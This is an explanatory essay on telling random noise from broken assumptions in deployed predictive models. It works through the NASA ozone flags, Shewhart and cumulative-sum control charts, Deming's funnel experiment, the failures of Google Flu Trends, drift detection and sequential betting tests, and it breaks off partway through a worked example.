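# Telling noise from paradigm failure in a deployed model's anomalies

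## What an isolated error is and what a broken assumption is

A deployed model is a model, statistical or learned, whose outputs people use to act on the world: to grant a loan, set a price or call a doctor to a bedside. Every such model makes mistakes. Most of them are noise, meaning errors of the kind and number one should expect while every assumption behind the model holds. Others arise because an assumption has stopped holding, or never held. An anomaly is any output or outcome outside what the model predicted or what the people who run it expected, and a single anomaly rarely shows which sort of error it is. (Both "anomaly" and "paradigm", a word that comes up below, owe much of their present sense to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences change.)

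### The ozone readings

In October 1983 NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite recorded less ozone over Antarctica than anyone had reliably measured before. A British team led by Joseph Farman announced the loss in May 1985, using ground measurements, and a story spread that NASA's computers had discarded the satellite's evidence of it as bad data. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim investigated the story in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), which includes a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. The software kept every reading but flagged any below 180 Dobson units (one unit is a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick) as possibly wrong. Such readings were flagged because no reliable measurement had ever been that low, and a few bad readings were inevitable when one of the satellite's two ozone instruments alone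 took some 50 million a year.

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that there was also a technical reason for distrust. The software calculated total ozone using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, whose totals ranged from 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process anything far outside that range.

Processing ran about nine months late, so the team didn't see the October 1983 data until mid-1984, when they noticed a sudden jump in flags. They first suspected the equipment, because the satellite was in its sixth year and NASA had designed it to last one. After ruling that out, they compared the satellite's readings with those from the South Pole, the only ground station whose figures they had. The station's reading was about 300 units, while the satellite's was less than 180. The station's figure was wrong because its observers had used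 the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew that yet. In October 1984 new readings from the same station agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted an abstract to a conference in Prague for the following August, but Farman's paper came out first.

Farman's account was more critical of the NASA team. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's (2017) *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, he said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. The December abstract favours the NASA team's version, at least for the second half of 1984.

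To the team that summer, the low readings might have been a few bad transmissions, a failing sensor, a real fall in ozone, or a sign that the accepted chemistry was mistaken. Each possibility called for a different response.

### What a deployed model takes for granted

A model in commercial or medical use predicts an outcome $Y$ from inputs $X$ and rests on at least four assumptions.

One assumption is that the inputs keep the distribution $P(X)$ they had in training. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that the usual performance guarantees depend on this. Another is that the relation between inputs and outcomes, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same, so a borrower with a given income and history is as likely to default next year as last year. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them.

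People also tend to forget the assumption that errors are independent, because it does not affect the average. With independent errors, 10,000 decisions at a 2% error rate produce an average of 200 errors, with a standard deviation of about 14 ($\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}$). If errors instead arrive in batches of ten, because one bad record feeds ten decisions, the average is still 200 but the standard deviation rises to about 44. A total of 260 would be very unlikely in the first case but fairly ordinary in the second.

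Finally, the measure of success has to measure what people think it measures. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *The Deming System of Profound Knowledge*, describes a factory inspector who kept the recorded defect rate below 10% because she feared that 300 people would otherwise lose their jobs. Her figures would have looked steady however many defective items the factory made. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in 2025 workshops held by the US standards institute NIST raised the same worry about AI systems. They cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

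### Four sources of an anomaly

The table uses a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. The example comes from *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The cases of noise and paradigm failure were invented to go with it.

| Source | What has happened | In the subscription model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
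| Noise | Nothing new; the error is one of the expected number | A keen listener happens to cancel | Leave the model alone |
| Local fault | A part has broken, and every basic assumption still stands | A failed join between two data tables fills some listeners' activity with zeros | Repair the join |
| Changed quantity | A number has moved inside a model whose form is still right | Listeners really do play less, and more of them cancel | Estimate the number again, by retraining or recalibrating |
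| Paradigm failure | An assumption on which the model and its usual repairs depend is false | Employers start buying accounts in bulk, so a listener's habits no longer bear on who cancels | Build a different model |

Confusing a local fault with a changed quantity can cause serious errors, because both can produce the same inputs. If recorded activity falls, the listeners may have lost interest, in which case more of them will cancel, or their records may have gone missing, in which case they are no more likely to cancel than before. To measure the damage from this confusion, Leest and colleagues estimated a classifier's current performance without looking at who had actually cancelled, as anyone running such a model usually must, because outcomes arrive months late.

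The researchers compared two standard methods of estimating the model's F1 score on new cases. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, which assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs each new case with an old one and keeps the old outcome, which assumes that only the records have changed. When listeners' behaviour had changed, importance weighting's estimate was off by 0.01 and optimal transport's by 0.41. When the researchers set activity to zero in a random half of the rows, to mimic a failed join, the errors were 0.16 and 0.05. With both changes at once, the errors were 0.11 and 0.36, both larger than the error from assuming that nothing had changed (0.06).

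These were simulated faults in one dataset, so the exact figures will not carry over. The underlying difficulty will remain, because the recorded inputs are not enough to determine which process changed, and someone has to inspect the join.

The ozone readings show that the same anomaly can have different sources in different models. In the satellite software, the source was a quantity that had moved out of range. The team extended the standard profiles downward by extrapolation, and the resulting maps came close to those later made with proper profiles. The chemists' models predicted the first losses from industrial gases at an altitude of about 40 kilometres and a change in total ozone of about 1% a decade. They lacked a set of reactions on the surface of ice particles in polar clouds, a field that was new in the 1980s, as the NASA scientist Pawan Bhartia recalled in an interview with Hansen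 (2012), *Discovering the ozone hole*. A better estimate of an existing reaction rate would not have supplied the missing reactions, so this was a paradigm failure, at least for the polar regions.

### A normal total with an abnormal pattern

Suppose the same model, with its 2% error rate, makes its 10,000 decisions across several clinics. It makes 200 errors, as expected, so the total looks normal. But 60 of those errors fall in one clinic that handles 5% of the cases, giving that clinic an error rate of 12%. At a 2% rate, its 500 cases should produce about 10 errors, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 60 errors is about 16 standard deviations too high.

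The low error count at the other clinics also needs explaining. They made 140 errors, a rate of about 1.5%, where 190 would be expected. The clinic may have got worse in the same month that the rest got better. More likely, the 2% was always an average of a lower rate at the other clinics and a higher rate at this one, so the assumption of a common rate was false from the day the model went into use. Comparing the clinic's error rate with its own past rate would distinguish between these explanations.

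A stratum is a subgroup examined separately, such as this clinic. When many strata are examined, some will stand out by luck. With 20 clinics of 500 cases each, all with a true error rate of 2%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one clinic reaches 17 errors. Seventeen errors would therefore be weak evidence, but 60 is far more than chance would produce in any of the 20 clinics.

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, describe the same pattern in recommendation models, whose measured accuracy can hold steady while outcomes for a legally protected group get worse. The ozone flags also fit this pattern. They clustered in one place in one season, while readings from the rest of the world were normal.

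### How much one anomaly should count

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an anomaly should raise the suspicion that an assumption is broken. It is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(\text{not } B \mid A)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)} \times \frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(A \mid \text{not } B)}$$

Here $B$ is the hypothesis that an assumption is broken and $A$ is the anomaly. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how many times more likely the anomaly is if the assumption is broken than if it is sound.

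Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assumption is broken, or odds of 1 to 99, and that the anomaly is ten times as likely if the assumption is broken as if it holds. The anomaly then raises the odds to 10 to 99, a chance of about 9%, so the assumption is still probably fine. A second, independent anomaly of the same strength raises the odds to 100 to 99, a chance of about 50%, and a third such anomaly raises the chance to about 91%.

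This reasoning requires the anomalies to be independent. If a failed join caused the first anomaly, it will cause the same one tomorrow, whether or not anything deeper is wrong. The likelihood ratio for the repeat must be conditioned on the first anomaly, which brings it close to 1. If the repeat has a probability of 0.95 with the assumption broken and 0.90 with it sound, the chance that the assumption is broken rises only from 9.2% to 9.6%. A thousand repeats of one fault therefore amount to a single observation, though they can look like overwhelming evidence.

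This is why the number of flags could not settle the matter for NASA. They came from two instruments, but both flew on the same ageing satellite and depended on standard profiles that stopped at 200 units, so a satellite malfunction could have produced all of them. The South Pole station depended on neither the satellite nor the profiles, so its normal reading deserved weight, although it turned out to be wrong. Suppose a normal reading at the Pole was ten times likelier if the satellite was at fault than if the ozone had really gone. That one reading would cut the odds of a real loss from 10 to 99 back to 1 to 99.

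The result depends on the two numbers that go into the calculation. If the starting chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, the two independent anomalies raise it to only 9%, not 50%. Few teams have measured either number. Engineers typically rely on individual judgment to write alert rules, according to *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025). One example it gives is a rule that raises an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%.

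### Overreacting and explaining away

One can treat noise as a real change or dismiss a real change as noise. Deming called the first error tampering, and his funnel experiment shows how it makes results worse. Someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target, and they scatter. In one version the funnel stays put; in another the experimenter moves it after every drop, by the size of the last miss and in the opposite direction. Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* gives Deming's results for 15 drops. The average squared miss works out to 7.6 with the funnel left alone and 20.7 with the corrections.

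Each correction carries the previous drop's scatter into the next result. If $e_n$ is the random scatter of drop $n$, the corrected funnel sits at $-e_{n-1}$ and the marble lands at $e_n - e_{n-1}$. In the long run this doubles the variance (in the 15 drops it rose somewhat more). A team that retunes its model after every bad prediction is doing much the same thing.

But this result also assumes that errors are independent. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that adjustment rarely does harm in the continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. If successive errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance after correction is $2(1-\rho)$ times the original, so correction helps when $\rho$ exceeds one half. Whether a quick correction counts as tampering therefore depends on how well the last error predicts the next.

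Explaining anomalies away is easier at first, but the harm continues. The clinic above makes 50 more errors than it should in every 10,000 decisions for as long as people look only at the total. Naveed and colleagues note that a system can stay available and return technically valid answers while its predictions deteriorate. The consequences were mild in NASA's case, where Schmidt judges that others would soon have found the ozone hole anyway, with much the same effect on policy.

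Nobody can eliminate both mistakes, since a monitor slow to raise a false alarm (a signal when nothing has changed) is also slow to catch a real change. The engineer Walter Shewhart devised the control chart to pick out variation with an assignable cause, meaning a specific cause that can be found, and *Impact of process tampering on variation* describes the chart as an attempt to keep both mistakes reasonably rare. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a needless intervention causes a loss of $F$ and leaving a broken model in place causes a loss of $M$, intervening is worthwhile once the odds of a broken assumption exceed $F/M$. After the single anomaly of the earlier example, at odds of 10 to 99, that means intervening only if a miss would be about ten times as harmful as a false alarm, which might well be true of a sepsis alarm but probably not of a music recommendation.

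Little is known about how often existing monitors make either mistake in real use. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report tests in live production.

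## Control charts, tried on Google Flu Trends

A control chart is a graph of one measurement over time, with a line at its usual level and limits above and below it. Shewhart proposed it in a one-page memo in May 1924, while working on telephone equipment for what became Bell Labs. The company buried its amplifiers, so failures were expensive. Its engineers had already noticed that adjusting a production process after every defect made the output more variable.

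Shewhart attributed variation to two kinds of cause. Chance causes are numerous, small and always present, and together they scatter the results over a range that stays much the same from week to week. Assignable causes, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material, add to this variation. Deming, who spread Shewhart's ideas through Japanese industry after the war, called the two kinds common and special causes. A process with only chance causes is "in control", meaning that it is predictable, though it may still perform badly. A model that gets 30% of its cases wrong every day is in control, and looking for a special cause of Tuesday's errors will not improve it.

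### A chart for an error rate

Suppose a model has a 2% error rate and handles 1,000 cases a day, and that outcomes arrive soon enough for someone to count the errors. (Where they don't, teams turn to drift tests, which need no outcomes.) If errors are independent, the daily rate has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times 0.98}{1000}}\approx 0.44\%$$

The centre line is at 2%, and the limits are three standard deviations to either side, at about 0.7% and 3.3%. The model should make about 20 errors a day, and the chart signals at 34 or more or at 6 or fewer. A low signal is also worth investigating, since a sudden improvement may mean that some outcomes have stopped arriving.

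If readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside three-sigma limits by chance. That share is at most about 5% for any distribution with a single peak and about 11% for any distribution. Shewhart knew these results but held that only evidence that the limits worked in practice could justify using them.

Statisticians usually describe such a chart by its average run length, the average number of readings before it signals. For the 2% model, the exact binomial probability of a false alarm is 0.27% a day, which gives an average run length of about 376 days. That averages roughly one false alarm a year, but the waits vary a lot, and the chance of at least one in any given year is about 62%. A team with 20 such charts, one per clinic, should expect a false alarm about every 19 days.

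If the error rate rises to 3%, the chance of a signal on any one day is 25%, and the average wait for one is four days. If it rises only to 2.5%, the daily chance is just under 5% and the average wait is 21 days, during which the model makes about 105 extra errors.

All of this assumes that errors are independent. If they arrive in batches of ten, as in the earlier example, the chart signals on 27% of the days when nothing new is wrong. The usual remedy is to estimate the standard deviation from the differences between successive days instead of from the binomial formula, because those differences include the variation the batches add.

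### Run rules and cumulative sums

A chart that looks at one reading at a time wastes information. Five days at 2.6% are more suspicious than one, though none of them comes near the limit. Run rules make use of such patterns. Western Electric, the telephone company's manufacturing arm, published the best-known set in a 1956 handbook by a committee that Bonnie Small formed. Under these rules the chart signals if:

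- one reading falls more than three standard deviations from the centre line;
- two out of three successive readings fall more than two standard deviations away, on the same side;
- four out of five fall more than one standard deviation away, on the same side;
- eight in a row fall on the same side of the centre line.

Chance alone produces a run of eight about once every 255 readings ($2^8-1$). Writers have argued for anything from six to nine, and each extra reading roughly doubles the wait, from 63 readings for a run of six to 511 for a run of nine. Combining rules also adds false alarms. With all four in force, an undisturbed process gives a false alarm every 92 readings or so on average, instead of every 370. Anyone who picks the rule after seeing the data will get even more, because almost any series contains some pattern.

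The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses directly. For a rise in the error count it tracks

$$S_t=\max(0,\; S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k)$$

starting from $S_0=0$, where $x_t$ is the day's count, $\mu$ the expected count and $k$ an allowance. It signals when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$, and a mirror-image sum watches for falls. Common choices are half a standard deviation for $k$ and five for $h$, which for the 2% model come to about 2.2 and 22 errors. Each day therefore adds whatever it has above 22.2 errors and subtracts whatever it falls short, and the sum never goes below zero. Suppose the counts on seven days are 24, 27, 22, 28, 26, 25 and 29. None is near 34, but the sum goes 1.8, 6.6, 6.4, 12.2, 16.0, 18.8, 25.6, and the chart signals on the seventh day.

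The table gives average run lengths for independent, normally distributed readings.

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart chart, three-sigma limits | Cumulative sums, $k=0.5\sigma$, $h=5\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative-sum column comes close to a formula due to David Siegmund. With the shift $\delta$, $k$ and $h$ all in standard deviations, and with $\Delta=\delta-k$ and $b=h+1.166$, the average run length of a one-sided sum is about

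$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b}+2\Delta b-1}{2\Delta^2}$$

For the rise from 2% to 2.5%, a shift of about 1.1σ, this gives eight or nine days, compared with 21 for the Shewhart chart. The Shewhart chart is slightly quicker only for very large shifts, and many teams run both. When either chart signals, teams need further readings to tell a lasting shift from a single outlier.

### Errors too rare to count by the day

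An error-rate chart has a lower limit only if the expected number of errors is above about nine. A clinic with 100 cases a day and a 2% error rate expects two errors a day, so even a day with no errors cannot signal an improvement. The problem gets worse as errors get rarer. With one error per 10,000 cases and 1,000 cases a day, two errors in one day trigger a signal, and the chart cannot register any improvement.

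The alternative is to chart the number of cases between errors. These gaps average 10,000 cases. By luck, about one in 740 would be shorter than 14 cases, and about as many would be longer than 66,000. A gap outside that range is about as surprising as a reading outside three-sigma limits, and a very long gap is evidence that the error rate has fallen.

Before the first error there are no gaps to chart, but a run of cases without errors still sets a bound on the error rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand cases without an error are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, and it takes 30,000 to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. Here too the trials have to be independent, so if a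 thousand decisions come from only 100 separate records, the bound is 3%.

### Adjusting only on a signal

In Deming's funnel experiment, moving the funnel after every drop to cancel the last miss doubled the variance of the results. Deming also tried two worse rules. In one, the experimenter places the funnel as far from the target as the last marble landed, but on the opposite side, and the marbles swing back and forth ever more widely. In the other, the experimenter places the funnel directly over the last marble, and the marbles wander off, with a variance that grows in proportion to the number of drops. A team that keeps retraining a model on its own latest outputs risks a similar drift.

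A control chart guards against this by giving people a reason to leave the process alone on most days. Suppose someone ignores the chart and retunes the 2% model every evening, with each correction exactly cancelling that day's excess or shortfall. The standard deviation of the daily count rises from 4.4 to 6.3 errors, and readings fall outside the original limits about one day in 30 instead of one in 370. Someone who didn't know about the retuning would conclude that the process had frequent assignable causes, and might well retune it more.

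### What Google Flu Trends predicted

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate how much flu there was in the United States about a week or two before official figures came out. The official figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects reports from clinics on the share of visits that are for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. Google's engineers took the 50 million most common search queries, kept the 45 whose weekly volume best matched the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007, and fitted one equation:

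$$\operatorname{logit} I(t)=\alpha\,\operatorname{logit} Q(t)+\varepsilon$$

Here $I$ is the share of visits, $Q$ is the share of searches that use the chosen queries, and $\operatorname{logit} p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The coefficient $\alpha$ was the same for every region and every week. On a season of data not used in the fitting, the average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97. But with 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries were bound to match by coincidence. Queries about high-school basketball were nearly chosen, because the basketball season overlaps with flu season.

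Within six months of launch, the system missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that flu-like illness accounted for 2.7% of visits at the national peak that spring, while Google's estimates never exceeded 1.5%. Over the whole wave, the estimates showed about 3% of the excess illness in the CDC's data. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency visits, while the estimate for New York State never exceeded 1.4%.

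In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a joint study by Google and the CDC, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) traced much of the shortfall to the choice of queries. Nearly half the search volume in the original model came from queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less than the CDC's figures would have predicted. Searches for "symptoms of flu" tracked the CDC's figures throughout. In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries, mostly about flu itself, and included the spring wave in its training data.

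The new model did well nationally that autumn. Cook and colleagues wrote that annual updates would continue, but the US model wasn't revised again until August 2013, after it had gone wrong again, this time by overestimating flu. In the winter of 2012–13 it estimated a peak of 10.6%, three weeks later than the CDC's peak of 6.1%. By the week ending 19 January 2013, when the CDC's figure was already falling, the gap between the two had reached 6.3 percentage points, according to a chart by Winstein (2013), *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*.

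### When a chart would have signalled

The natural chart is of the weekly error, Google's estimate minus the CDC's figure. By Cook and colleagues' figures, the original model's root-mean-square error between 2003 and March 2009 was 0.6 percentage points, so the three-sigma limits would be at about ±1.8 points. The national shortfall at the peak of the spring wave was at least 1.2 points and may have stayed inside them. A run rule, which signals after eight errors in a row in the same direction, would have done better. If every estimate from the week of 26 April was too low, it would have signalled in the week ending 20 June, well before the larger autumn wave. A separate chart for New York would have signalled almost at once.

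Correlation, the measure Google's team mainly used, was a poor substitute. Olson and colleagues found that the estimates explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in the national figures during the spring wave, because the two series rose and fell together, although one hardly moved. Cook and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29, over a somewhat longer period and without the two weeks of heaviest news coverage. In the 2012–13 season, the estimates explained 90% of the variation but showed 2.7 times the excess illness that the CDC recorded.

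The later overestimates began well before that season. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, found that the estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011. If the first eight were all high, a run-of-eight rule would have signalled in the week of 9 October 2011, plus a week or two for the CDC's figures to come in. The eight exceptions could have delayed the signal until week 72, at the end of December 2012, at the latest, if each had come after seven high weeks. If the exceptions fell at random, there is a 53% chance that none was in the first eight weeks, so the signal would most likely have come in the autumn of 2011, more than a year before the estimates made the news.

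The three-sigma rule would probably have taken much longer. The 2009 model's typical error before the pandemic was 0.5 points, which puts the limits at ±1.5. In the first week of 2012 the estimate was 65% too high, but because there was little flu, the error in percentage points was only a fifth of what it would be a year later. If the largest error of the 2012–13 season was 6.3 points, this one was at most 1.2, which is inside the limits. As Lazer and colleagues point out, Google's engineers judged errors in percentage points, which makes 2012–13 look like an isolated failure. Charting the error as a proportion of the CDC's figure shows two bad winters in a row.

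### Correlated errors

Last week's error predicted this week's, and the size of the error varied with the season, so these calculations are wrong to treat each week's error as an independent draw from the same distribution.

Suppose successive errors have a correlation of 0.8. The chance that one week's error has the same sign as the last is then $\tfrac12+\arcsin(0.8)/\pi$, or about 80%, instead of 50%. An unbiased system would produce a run of eight roughly every 20 weeks, compared with every 255 weeks if the errors were independent. The three-sigma rule also becomes unreliable if its limits come from week-to-week differences. Correlated errors change little between weeks, so the limits would be too narrow and nearly one week in five would fall outside them by chance. A single run of eight in October 2011 would therefore have been a reason to investigate, but not much more.

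The full 108-week record holds up better when errors are correlated from week to week. If the errors were independent, 100 high weeks would be almost nine standard deviations above the expected 54. With a correlation of 0.8, the 108 weeks carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the excess falls to about three and a half standard deviations, which is still hard to attribute to chance. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to about two and a half.

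But the correlation also counts against the system directly. If last week's error helps to predict this week's, the estimates are leaving out available information. Lazer and colleagues found that the revised model had an average error of 0.211 percentage points in the 2013–14 season. A regression that also used the CDC's recent figures, Google's recent errors and the time of year reduced this to 0.085. Thirty weeks of national data were too few for the difference to be statistically significant, but it was clearly significant across the ten regions.

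### Why it failed

Google's engineers blamed heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 season, which they said led healthy people to search for flu. In 2013 they changed the model to dampen sudden media-driven spikes. Olson and colleagues also thought media coverage was a possible cause. The explanation is plausible for the peak, since New York declared a public-health emergency in January 2013.

Lazer and colleagues doubt that it was the main cause. It doesn't account for the winter before, when the estimates were proportionally about as far off. Bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 caused scares at least as large, and the 2009 model performed relatively well in both periods, although it had been fitted to data from those years. They propose two other causes: changes to Google's search engine, and the decision to leave the CDC's past figures and the time of year out of the model. In June 2011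 Google announced that it was suggesting related searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes would be expected to increase flu-related searches even if no more people were ill. The first came two months before the long run of overestimates began, which is suggestive, but nobody outside Google could test the link properly because the company never published its list of queries.

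The 2013 revision partly tested the media explanation. It lowered estimates by about 12% where the old and new versions overlapped, but estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and the errors were still correlated. Lazer and colleagues put the new peak about 30% too high, while Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, put it 9% too high.

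Lazer (2014), in *Mistaken Analysis*, identifies the underlying assumption as a constant relationship between flu-related searches and flu, which the equation represents with a fixed $\alpha$. If only the value of $\alpha$ had changed, updating it would repair the model, and Google in effect tried this twice, with new queries each time. But if the relationship keeps changing whenever Google alters its search page, refitting every few years cannot keep up. By that argument, this was a paradigm failure of any model that uses searches alone with a fixed coefficient, though the searches could still have been useful.

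### Later reappraisals

Martin and colleagues kept Google's estimates and changed what they were used for. Their correction starts from the CDC's preliminary figure for last week and uses only the relative change in Google's estimate since then:

$$\frac{C_i-C_{i-1}}{C_{i-1}}=c\,\frac{G_i-G_{i-1}}{G_{i-1}}$$

where $C$ is the CDC's figure, $G$ is Google's estimate and $c$ came out at 0.65. If Google's estimate rises by 20% in a week, the corrected figure is 13% above the CDC's last one. An estimate that is always 70% too high does no harm, because the 70% cancels out. For 2010–13 the sum of squared errors fell from 177.4 to 12.1, and the estimated peak in 2012–13 was 2% too low instead of 74% too high. Data from 2010–12 alone gave $c=0.66$, so Google could have made the correction before the bad winter. The coefficient was less stable elsewhere. It ranged from 0.35 to 1.0 between regions,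 and the first months of the 2013 model gave 1.1.

Repeating the CDC's preliminary figure from the week before gave a sum of 17.0, a tenth of Google's. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that last week's figure forecast better than Flu Trends, and argued that simple rules adapt quickly and resist overfitting. Castle's *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* agrees that complex models should have to beat such rules, but doubts that simplicity is what makes them accurate, and its title raises adaptability as a possible alternative. The funnel arithmetic favours adaptability, because repeating the last reading forecasts badly when readings are independent but well when they change slowly, as flu readings do.

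The most favourable reassessment is Kandula and Shaman's *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019). They object that earlier studies compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, which take two or three weeks or more to settle. Officials at the time had only the CDC's first, partial figures, which had errors of their own. Google's mean squared error was still about 2.5 times that of these first figures, leaving out 2012–13. Correcting Google's estimates with the previous three weeks of both series cut their error by 44%, to below that of the CDC's first figures, which also came out later than Google's. For 2012–13, the correction cut the error from 5.75 to 0.62, or by 89% (the abstract gives 80%). Adding the corrected estimates also improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead.

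Two other studies had similar results. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* constantly refitted the relationship between searches and illness, and found that adding Flu Trends data to past flu levels cut the error by 16% to 53%, depending on the length of the training period. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* presents a self-correcting model that drew its search data entirely from public sources and outperformed the last version of Flu Trends. The successful versions all used recent official figures to correct the search-based estimates, whereas the original was designed to work without those figures. Google stopped publishing Flu Trends estimates in 2015.

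### Causes and baselines

A run of high readings in October 2011 would have given Google's engineers a reason to look for a cause, but it would not have shown whether the cause was news coverage, a redesigned search page or a poor set of queries. The cause could even have been in the CDC figures used in the subtraction, because the share of visits that are for flu depends on how many people see a doctor for anything else. Martin and colleagues note that the official peak in Christmas week of 2012 may partly reflect the drop in other visits over the holidays, since the number of flu visits peaked two weeks later. Telling these causes apart would have required other evidence, such as the volume of each query before and after a change to the search page.

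A chart is also only as reliable as its baseline period. Limits for Flu Trends based on the years used to fit the model would have been too narrow, because a model nearly always does better on the data it was fitted to. The original model explained 91% of the variation in the national figures in those years and 64% afterwards. A baseline that starts too late can instead hide errors. If someone had set the centre line at the average proportional error for the winter of 2011–12, an overestimate of more than half would have counted as normal. A chart of the overall 2% error rate would miss the bad clinic for the same reason.

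## Drift tests, tried on a hospital sepsis alarm

Charting a model's errors requires knowing which predictions were wrong, and hospitals often learn this late or never. If a model predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, a month passes before anyone can score today's predictions. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking in the meantime how well the model predicts survival at five days. Another option is a drift test, which compares recent data with data from a period when the model worked. Some drift tests use only the model's inputs, which are available immediately.

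### Changed inputs, changed frequencies and changed relations

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$ gives the probability of every combination of the two. It splits into two factors:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural primary-care practices. The hospital will see different patients, but a patient with given symptoms may be just as likely as before to have a given disease. In label shift, outcomes become more or less frequent but $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. For example, more people have flu every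 winter, but the symptoms are the same. In concept drift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes but $P(x)$ does not. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of statins, which made older models of heart disease miscalibrated because people with the same risk factors no longer had the same risk.

Label shift usually changes $P(y\mid x)$ too, so it can look like concept drift. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of people without flu do. A feverish patient then has about a 30% chance of having flu in summer, when 5% of patients have it, and a 67% chance in winter, when 20% do. A model fitted in summer would be badly wrong in winter, but correcting it requires only the new frequency of flu, because the fever rates in people with and without flu haven't changed.

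### Watching the error rate

Where outcomes do arrive, the simplest detectors watch the error rate. João Gama and colleagues published an early one, the Drift Detection Method, in 2004. After each case $i$ it computes the share of errors so far, $p_i$, and the standard deviation of that share, $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It remembers the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i+s_i$ was lowest, and signals drift when

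$$p_i+s_i\ \ge\ p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$$

At two standard deviations it gives a warning and starts storing cases, so that a replacement model can learn from them if the alarm follows.

If the model's error rate jumps from 2% to 5% after 5,000 cases, the method needs about 750 more cases to signal. If the jump comes after 50,000 cases, it needs about 2,200 more, because $p_i$ is an average over the model's whole life and rises more slowly after a longer period at the lower rate.

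Repeating an ordinary significance test on the accumulated data after every new case is certain to produce a false alarm eventually.

### Betting against an acceptable risk

A sequential test lets a team check after every case without this penalty. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, before each case, that the model will get it wrong. The odds are fair if the model's risk is exactly the highest acceptable level, $r$. Let $L_t$ be the loss on case $t$, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. The gambler's wealth is then

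$$W_t=W_{t-1}\bigl[1+\lambda_t\,(L_t-r)\bigr],\qquad W_0=1$$

where the stake $\lambda_t$ lies between 0 and $1/r$ and may depend on earlier cases but not on the current one.

If the risk is still acceptable, $L_t-r$ averages zero or less whatever has happened before, so no system of stakes makes the wealth grow on average. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20 units. The expected wealth is still at most 1 whenever they stop, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. More generally, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, as Jean Ville proved in 1939. This bound covers all times together, so a team can check the wealth as often as it likes.

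Here is a short run with $r=20\%$ and a constant stake of 2. Each error multiplies the wealth by $1+2\times0.8=2.6$, and each correct decision multiplies it by $1-2\times0.2=0.6$.

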